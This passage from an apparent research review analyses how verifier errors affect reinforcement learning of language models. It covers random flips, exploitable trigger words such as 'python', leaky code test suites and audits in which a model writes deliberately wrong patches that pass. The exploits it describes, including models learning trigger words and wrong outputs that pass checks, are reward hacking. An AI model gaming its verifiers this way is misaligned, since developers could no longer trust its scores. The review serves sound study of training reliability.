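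Hossain and colleagues found that errors confined to a few judges can lower the measured correlation between judges even as majority verdicts get worse, so a panel can look more independent while becoming less reliable.

Agreement is most useful for finding exploitable errors when the raters have different weaknesses and judge answers from the model in training. Even then, some trusted checks should go to answers that every rater accepted, because reviewing only disputed answers would miss mistakes that all the raters share. If unanimous verdicts were wrong as often as in Kohli's panel, 50 checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At GDPval's $86 per review, they would cost $4,300. The reviewers would need more time or better tools than the original raters, or they might accept the same wrong answers.

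## Injected verifier errors in tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check a task's answers exactly, researchers can add errors of their own design to the verifier and measure the model's true performance throughout training. If the errors are random, Youden's J usually predicts whether the model will improve and gives a rough idea of how fast. If the model can learn to trigger the errors, neither J nor any other average error rate predicts the outcome. In one experiment, training with a verifier that made almost no mistakes at the start destroyed the model's ability, while training with another that accepted half of all wrong answers did little harm.

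### How random error weakens the learning signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
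3. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected answer has −0.58. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

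If the verifier makes random errors, a right answer scores 1 with a probability equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong answer scores 1 with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. Right answers therefore outscore wrong ones by J on average, where J is the difference between these rates. Subtracting the group average from every score leaves this gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, σ is √(q(1 − q)).

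For example, if a model is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.7 and σ is just under 0.5, so the gap is 1.41. An exact verifier would give a gap of 2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this gap does over a whole training run. If w is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, then in the simplest case w changes at a rate proportional to

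−(J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]².

When J is positive, w falls toward zero, so noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. When J is zero, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so training favors neither. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. With a KL penalty, training instead settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so noise also lowers final accuracy.

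Rater agreement would be a good index in this setting, except that it does not show the sign of J. If two verdicts on the same answer err independently, the kappa formula given earlier implies that the gap is √kappa times the gap under an exact verifier. The verifier in the example has a kappa of 0.49, so its gap is 70 per cent of the exact verifier's.

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times, with no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of new problems before training.

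| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the order of J, with a sharp change at J = 0. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

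The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. At the starting accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives accepts 4 per cent of all answers and the one with only false positives accepts 74 per cent, so the gaps are 1.56 and 0.68 respectively. On hard problems, false positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do, even when both are random and J is the same. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference between the two settings to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours the verifier with only false positives.

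### Random flips, and models that don't follow J

Flipping verdicts at a rate e gives a J of 1 − 2e. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. With 40 per cent flipped, J is 0.2, so learning should take about five times as long. But the model's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, levelled off within 150 steps. It rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. With 50 per cent flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

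Results in programming are similar. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the clean runs at flip rates up to 20 per cent and about two points lower at 30 per cent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. At 20 per cent, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Peak scores fell by 8 points at a flip rate of 40 per cent and by 30 points at 50 per cent.

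When 50 per cent of the test verdicts were flipped, their J was zero, but the score still peaked at 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. The flips did not affect a separate penalty for answers without a code block, so the J of the whole reward was not zero and the model could still learn from the penalty.

Both studies flipped the verdicts on all of a question's answers together. Plesner and colleagues also tried flipping verdicts one at a time and found this more harmful, although Lv and colleagues argue that it would hardly matter. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 with group flips and 0.863 with single flips, compared with 0.884 without noise. Only two runs used single flips, but a second model showed a larger difference in the same direction.

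The formula for the gap suggests a reason. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at an error rate e of 10 per cent, the average signal is 1 − 2e times the clean one, or 80 per cent. With single flips, the loss depends on how many answers are right. If half are, the signal is again 80 per cent. If only one in 16 is, about 1.5 wrong answers are also accepted, and the signal drops to 54 per cent. On hard questions, the same error rate therefore weakens the signal more when errors flip answers separately than when they flip whole groups.

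Some models fail long before J reaches zero. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which Lv and colleagues trained in the same way as Qwen, collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped. J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers the more specific explanation that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well a model already handles the particular task. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B coped with flawed rewards in mathematics and Llama did not. With random rewards, both models improved on some easier logic tasks, but neither improved on the hard ones.

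Scores can also rise even when J is zero, as it is for a purely random reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic, random rewards produced only marginal and unstable gains. The cause remains in dispute, but high tolerance of noise on an old benchmark should be given little weight.

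An index measured on the task can't account for any of this. Llama and Qwen had the same problems and the same flip rate.

### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that each model started at roughly 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent when trained with an exact verifier. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on new questions for 500 steps, with one type of verifier error in each run. The table gives accuracy on 500 further questions after training.

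| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
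| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the systematic false negatives slowed learning, and in one case OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps. When the verifier accepted near misses, learning plateaued because by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every answer, which made almost all the advantages zero.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned different behaviour along with each one. With "Certainly", they began their answers with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

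J would not have predicted the failure. The "python" verifier accepts every correct answer, so its J is 1 minus its false-positive rate. J was close to 1 at the start of training, because few answers contained the word "python", and it could never fall below zero. By Rad's formula, training should have succeeded or at worst stalled.

The formula fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time, an answer without "python" in it scores 0.2 on average, but an answer with it always scores 1. Training therefore favours the word, even if answers containing it are almost never right.

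J can also greatly underestimate how well training will go. In another run, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, so J started near zero, but the rejections only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and its arithmetic improved as well.

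### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage to measure how the trigger relates to good work. To calculate it, they score a sample of answers with the exact verifier, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger.

In the earlier group of eight answers, the two right answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. A phrase that appears in one right answer and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or 0.58. If it appears only in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A phrase that appears in all eight has a conditional advantage of zero, because it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

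They tested this on about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model with each one as the trigger. Before training, they had estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage from 10,240 answers by the untrained model. All the phrases appeared in between 5 and 15 per cent of answers. They describe four cases in detail:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
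|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase with a negative advantage tended to die out, because the model was also rewarded for right answers, which seldom contained the phrase. Phrases with a positive advantage spread whether common or rare, since right answers often contained them. This led to a plateau, because once the model used the phrase every time, it no longer needed to be right.

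The four cases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, because the two phrases with negative products had the best and the worst outcomes. It's more accurate to say that the sign of the conditional advantage determines which kind of failure is possible, and that when the sign is negative, the initial frequency helps determine whether the failure happens.

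Conditional advantage is a forecast made before training, and it worked reasonably well here, but it requires an exact verifier and someone has to know or guess the trigger. Single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases did. "Python" was rare at the start and still caused a collapse, although a rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage would normally have faded.

The forecast also depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues trained a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the same flawed verifier. This model never wrote "python", so the flaw did not harm it.

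A trigger's correlation with good work can also change during training. Lv and colleagues rewarded a model only for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose to 70.2 per cent, nearly as high as with exact checking, because the phrases usually accompanied sound reasoning. A measurement taken at the start would therefore have shown the trigger to be helpful. The score later fell because the model had begun to revisit its own steps so many times that it reached its length limit before giving an answer.

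### A narrower error that did more harm

The verifier that accepted near misses did so both above and below the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, allowing near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The new verifier made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

The likely reason is that a one-sided range biases the model. Suppose the right answer is 80 and the model's sums are usually off by a few points in either direction. If the verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88, the model's safest target is 80, the right answer. If it accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that the one-sided range teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

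Both verifiers accept all correct answers, so the one-sided verifier also has the higher J at the start. Choosing by either average accuracy or J would have meant picking the wrong verifier.

The effect of an error also depends on how consistently the verifier rewards it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80 per cent of the time, learning was badly delayed but the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, they didn't exploit the word at all, and training was close to normal. A check that catches a trick half the time may therefore be enough to stop a model from learning it, at least when the model can also earn reward by solving the task honestly.

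### How many trusted checks it takes

A developer with a flawed verifier can use an exact one for some training steps. In the arithmetic task, using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough for learning to continue, though more slowly, instead of plateauing. For the "python" trigger, sparse exact checks only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it took an exact check on every second step.

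In most cases the models kept using the trigger anyway. Once every answer contains the trigger, the flawed verifier scores them all the same and the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from the exact steps. It then learns to combine the trigger with correct work.

Checking these proportions of answers would be expensive on a task that needs paid review. Each run used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. At GDPval's $86 per review, checking a tenth of them would cost $1.1 million and checking half $5.5 million. How much a developer needs to spend depends on which error the verifier makes, which the checking-cost ratio doesn't measure.

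The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the results come from one simple task with handwritten errors, usually tested one at a time. Combined errors can have unpredictable effects. When a verifier both rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen's training was only delayed, because the model switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, while OLMo's training collapsed.

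### Wrong reference answers

A verifier can also be wrong because its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. They started with an existing set of supposedly incorrect answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 16.4 per cent were right or couldn't confidently be counted as wrong. This contamination had made earlier results look too favourable. They removed those answers and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

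A model trained only on wrong reference answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower, depending on the test, than one trained on correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained only on wrong references solved fewer problems than it had before training.

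Zhu and Kang call the mechanism a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong references were answers the model already tended to give, so it received 149 per cent more reward on average than with correct references. Its answers also became less varied, which made it less likely to produce correct ones.

J predicts poorly here too. When the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one particular mistake, so J is negative on every question. Rad's formula would predict a collapse, but with one attempt at each problem, the model did slightly better after training than before. One possible reason is that the mistake rewarded on one question is not rewarded on the next, whereas a word like "python" is rewarded on all of them.

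Random references did more damage. With arbitrary whole numbers in the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The verifier accepted almost no answers, right or wrong, so J was close to zero and accuracy shouldn't have changed much. GRPO may have worsened the drop by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the key by luck, its advantage is 3.9, more than twice that of the accepted answers in the group of eight.

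Zhu and Kang present their findings as a rebuttal to claims that training is robust to noise, including those of Lv and colleagues. They object that real verifiers are usually deterministic, so they repeat the same error each time a question recurs, whereas random flips average out. This is a good objection, but the two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest, because "fifty per cent noise" means different things in the two experiments. Lv's model lost about 4 points when 40 per cent of rewards were flipped and learned nothing at 50 per cent. With half the reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang's models finished 3 to 7 points behind clean training under each of five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, none of which consistently beat GRPO.

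One of the five was designed to correct for noisy rewards, but it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true average error rate. It assumes that errors don't depend on the question, which was false here.

The effect also occurs with errors already present in a dataset. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62 per cent of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

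### What an average leaves out

Gupta and Joshi find the same overall pattern across the 58 studies they review. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions, which they say include naturally leaky test suites, reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm. The structure of the error determines which of these outcomes is likely, and the error rate affects how large the loss is.

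The 58 studies provide weaker support than their number might suggest. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to the rest of the literature, so they didn't discover it independently. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the central results come from a single run. The contrast with Llama shows why the choice of model could matter a great deal. Still, the main claim doesn't depend on the number of studies, because a single controlled experiment is enough to show that two verifiers with the same average error can have opposite effects.

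A verifiability index that averages over a sample of answers weights each verifier error by how often it occurs in that sample, but training makes the errors that earn reward more common. The verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a false-positive rate of 50 per cent and lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. The "python" verifier lowered it by 85 points with a false-positive rate near zero, so an index based on average error would wrongly rate it as the safer of the two.

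Rater agreement does too. At Qwen's starting accuracy, two independent copies of the random verifier would have a kappa of only 0.17, while two copies of the "python" verifier would agree on every answer and have a kappa of 1.

The indices still don't predict the training outcome when they are measured on the task instead of the verifier. Anyone with a calculator can check a sum immediately at almost no cost, and everyone will agree on the result. The arithmetic task is therefore about as checkable as a task can be by all three indices, yet final accuracy on it ranged from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

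The indices could still rank tasks correctly if real verifiers have exploitable errors more often on tasks that people find hard to check. Experiments with injected errors can't test this, because the researchers chose the errors, and nobody would knowingly use a verifier that accepts any answer containing "python". Testing it would require measuring how often exploitable errors occur in real verifiers across tasks that are easy and hard to check.

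But even a correct diagnosis of the verifier's flaws might only give a probability of failure. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned mathematics from a judge that could accept empty answers as correct. Ten runs differed only in their random seeds, and five of them collapsed.

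## Audits made before training and checked against what followed

Researchers can check code test suites for naturally occurring errors before training begins. Zhang's audit, the best study of this kind, predicted exposure to these errors well, but little damage followed. Judge accuracy and reward-model benchmark scores, which developers can also measure before training, have a more mixed record.

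### How often test suites accept wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which a project's own tests decide whether a patch works. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for each task, with up to three rounds in which it could learn from earlier failures. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks (29 per cent), including 9 in the first round. On R2E-Gym, a similar set of training tasks, the model had one attempt per task, and a wrong patch passed on 4 of 16. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be between about 18 and 42 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and between about 10 and 50 per cent on R2E-Gym.

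The SWE-bench audit cost about 12 cents a task in model fees, but repairing the tests was harder. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result also rejected the correct solution. A second model, which read the new tests without running them, had approved repairs on 10 of 11 tasks. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six rejected correct code. A stricter test suite can therefore replace false positives with false negatives.

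Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests inflate scores. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 14 points higher on the 14 hackable tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for difficulty as rated by human developers. The reported confidence interval, 11.8 to 16.5 points, accounts for variation between systems but not between the 49 tasks, which were the same for every system. If the tasks' average pass rates had a standard deviation of 35 points, for example, the gap would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. A higher pass rate also doesn't prove that the passing patches were wrong.

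Rajan identified training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with equal compute as a missing experiment. Zhang ran a version of it a month later.

### Two sets of runs that differ only in their tests

Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original, leaky tests, and the other rewarded those that passed the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, with 250 training problems, five random seeds, and 400 steps of GRPO with eight programs per group and no KL penalty. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on.

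Before the runs, Zhang preregistered the main tests, including a rule that the leaky arm could finish up to 1.5 points behind and still count as unharmed. The main runs used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. They were then repeated with two other model families, following a plan Zhang fixed before any data from those repeat runs existed.

For the audit, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original tests. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, leakiness is 0.4. If none pass the original tests, the problem has no score.

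Zhang compared leakiness with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation was 0.80 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 0.85), or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. About two thirds of the problems had a leakiness of zero. Among the rest the correlation was 0.92, so the audit predicted differences among the leaky problems as well as between leaky and clean ones.

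| | Qwen (1.5B) | DeepSeek (1.3B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and rewarded false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on problems flagged as leaky | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong programs | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Leaky arm: training programs passing both sets of tests | 50.0% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
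| Other arm: training programs passing the extra tests | 50.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |

None of the three verifiability indices could have produced this ranking, because the original tests on all 250 problems are automatic, cost almost nothing, finish quickly and give the same result when rerun.

The audit and the training count measure almost the same quantity at two different times, so the correlation between them is not very impressive as a forecast. If training doesn't change which mistakes a model makes, the two should match apart from sampling error. The important finding is that the mistakes stayed much the same during training.

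An extra test that wrongly rejects correct programs also makes a problem look leaky in both measurements, before and during training. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48 per cent (interval 36 to 60 per cent) were wrong programs. Most of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or resource limits. The audit was therefore partly predicting faults in the stricter tests.

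Sixteen samples can also miss a small leak. If 5 per cent of accepted programs are wrong, a set of 14 accepted samples, the median number in the audit, will contain no wrong ones about half the time. Programs written during training later exposed leaks on 74 problems that the audit had scored as clean, though this barely changed the estimated total. The audit is still useful for deciding which tests to fix, because the 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives.

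### Why exposure did not become damage

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other arm. On the held-out problems it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The upper bound of 0.75 points was well inside the 1.5-point margin, and the other two families also stayed inside it. The last two rows of the table show a similarly small difference on the training problems, even though the leaky arm's programs counted only if they passed both sets of tests.

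But both arms gained only about 2 points overall, with 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and about 1.6 points on the rest. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that overall gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. The result rules out a large absolute loss, but a leak that removed a third of the gain would have been hard to detect.

The model probably had no trick it could reuse across problems. Unlike the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments, a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem earns no reward on the other 249. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for known hacking methods found no examples. Conditional advantage, which predicted the effect of trigger phrases in arithmetic, would be hard to apply here because there is no single trigger to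 measure.

The untrained models were already making these mistakes. Zhang resampled them on 11 problems with persistent false positives. On nine, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Training kept rewarding these errors without making them more common. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last.

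False positives had opportunities to spread, because in 12 per cent of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong and training reinforced only wrong code. In most other groups, though, correct programs earned the same reward as false positives. The original tests still favoured correct programs on average, so J was positive and Rad's theory predicts that wrong answers will not take over.

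Zhang also looked for damage on individual held-out problems. In the Qwen runs, the leaky arm finished 1.6 points behind on problems with leaky tests and even on the others, but five problems accounted for 60 per cent of that gap. In the DeepSeek runs, the difference went the other way. This comparison is also a weak test of the audit, because the tests for held-out problems were never used to assign reward.

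Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm, to see whether exploitation would develop with longer training. The share of false positives didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is good evidence against growth over that period, but the Llama result is weaker because its runs had about a 63 per cent chance of missing a four-point rise.

It is still unclear whether these findings hold for larger models and longer programs, and the audit may become less reliable as a model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without reference answers correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak generators, but only 17 per cent from strong ones. Rajan's method might give a better warning for capable models, because it tests whether a determined attacker can find a wrong answer that passes, while Zhang's measures how often the current model produces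 one without searching for it. Nobody has compared how well the two methods predict the outcome of the same training run.

Both audits also depend on knowing which programs are really wrong. Zhang could use 105 extra tests per problem, but most work outside programming has nothing comparable. At GDPval's $86 per review, paying experts to check 14 accepted answers on each of 250 tasks would cost about $300,000.

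### Judge accuracy as a forecast

The obvious way to audit a language model used as a verifier is to test it on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a benchmark of 2,000 such answers, half of them right, each with a reference answer for the verifier to compare it with. They then used several of the verifiers to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The effects in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results.

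| Judge | Accuracy | Implied J | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Fell below its starting point |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Fell below its starting point |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Improved |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Improved |

These results are not enough to establish a general safety threshold between 81 and 92 per cent accuracy. With only four judges, there is a one in six chance that the two that helped would be the two most accurate even if accuracy made no difference. The two most accurate judges also differ from the others in size and training, and every run used the same starting model.

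All four judges have a positive J, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1 because half of the benchmark's answers are right. If their errors were random, all four should have helped. Yet a judge with a J of 0.62 made Yan's model worse, while Lv's model learned mathematics almost as well as usual with a J of 0.2. Either the judge's errors favoured particular kinds of wrong answer, or its J was much lower on the answers that the model wrote during training. Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to bias in the weaker judges' rewards, which fits either explanation.

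The ranking also depends on the test set. On the main benchmark, Math-Verify, a program that compares answers using fixed rules, scored 67.0 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 92.0. On a harder set, made from answers on which several strong judges disagreed, Math-Verify scored 76.0 per cent and Qwen3-4B 72.4. Much of Math-Verify's low score on the main benchmark came from multiple-choice and text answers, where it did little better than chance. Those errors should matter much less in training on mathematics, where most answers are probably numbers or expressions.

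Yan and colleagues also tried training without a feedback loop. A fixed model wrote 64 answers to each question, a judge filtered them, and another model trained on the accepted answers. Data filtered by gpt-oss-20b consistently produced a better model than data filtered by Llama-3.1-8B, which had scored 73 per cent on the benchmark. Accuracy should be a better guide in this setting, because the model writing the answers can't adapt to the judge's mistakes.

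Other comparisons show a weaker link between a judge's accuracy and training results. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a judge that is far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points when it replaced Math-Verify as the reward. In another case, training with a judge that worked through a checklist produced better models than training with more accurate, specialized reward models. A reward model for individual reasoning steps resisted deliberate attacks before training, but the model being trained still hacked it.

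### Reward-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the trained policy. Policies trained against reward models with similar accuracy also differed in how they overoptimized.

The choice of answers in the benchmark explains part of the problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems. For each one, they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted Gao's best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold scores. They then calculated

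γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve.

If the curves coincide, γ is 0. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, but it measures a gap between the curves, which can exist without gold reward falling. If gold reward rises steadily at half the proxy's rate, γ is 1 even though neither curve has peaked.

Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so they looked for a small benchmark that could predict γ. The table gives r², the share of variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for five of the 16 benchmark designs they tried. Two language models supplied the answers for best-of-n.

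| Answers compared in the benchmark | r², MetaMath-Mistral | r², Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written right answer, one wrong answer from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One right answer, three restyled versions of one wrong answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One right answer, one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One right answer, three wrong answers from different models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
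| Three right and three wrong answers from different models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the first row comes from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and it predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for the solutions a model wrote step by step. A reward model can score well on such pairs by recognizing length or style, even if it cannot tell right reasoning from wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, earlier work by largely the same group, also found that comparing a right answer with several wrong ones predicted policy results much better than RewardBench did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also supports using more answers. Adding answers per prompt improved the measurement more than adding prompts did for the same budget.

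These correlations probably overstate how well a benchmark would forecast a new training run. The benchmark problems and the problems used to measure γ both came from the same 500-problem test, and Kim and colleagues compared all 16 designs on the same 14 reward models, so the best design may have scored highest partly by luck. PPO provides a more independent check because it trains the policy. One of the designs that best predicted γ, with an r² near 0.9, had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results, while another design reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but with 14 reward models the gap between the two designs could easily be chance.

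The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. Across nine reward models, their design predicted best-of-n results in programming better than existing benchmarks did. In safety, its rank correlation was just above 0.6, but nine unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation that strong about one time in ten. RM-Bench, another existing benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with safety results, so choosing a reward model by its RM-Bench score would have favored models with worse safety results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that uses tests of both human preference and verifiable correctness to predict performance after training.

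Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's usual answers nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy gives right and wrong answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank every pair correctly, but the variance of the rewards is 0.25 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The theorem's minimum training time is proportional to 1/variance^(1/3), so it is about 14 times longer for the second model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should offset much of this particular difference, but Razin and colleagues report that their broader conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO.

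They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the policy. If a reward model gives answers A and B the same score and C a lower one, a policy that only produces A or B gets no signal from it, while a policy that produces A or C gets a clear signal, so no single benchmark score can be right for both policies. In some of their experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with more varied scores trained a better policy than the true reward did.

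This suggests one way rater agreement could predict slow learning. Wu found that flipped labels shrink the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, and a smaller gap means less variance. Developers can measure the variance before training, without any labels, by sampling answers from the model they plan to train and scoring them. A low value would suggest that training may be slow, but a high value could come from a reward model that scores wrong answers much higher than right ones.

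## Preference and rubric training broken down by task category

The existing data don't establish that a model trained on preferences gets worse first on the kinds of task where judges agree least, as it should if rater agreement predicts failure. In the closest comparison, a verifier was less reliable and gave more undeserved credit on science questions than on medical ones, but the model's answers lost more quality in medicine. Some of the earliest reported declines in quality were on tasks with reference answers, which are among the easiest to check.

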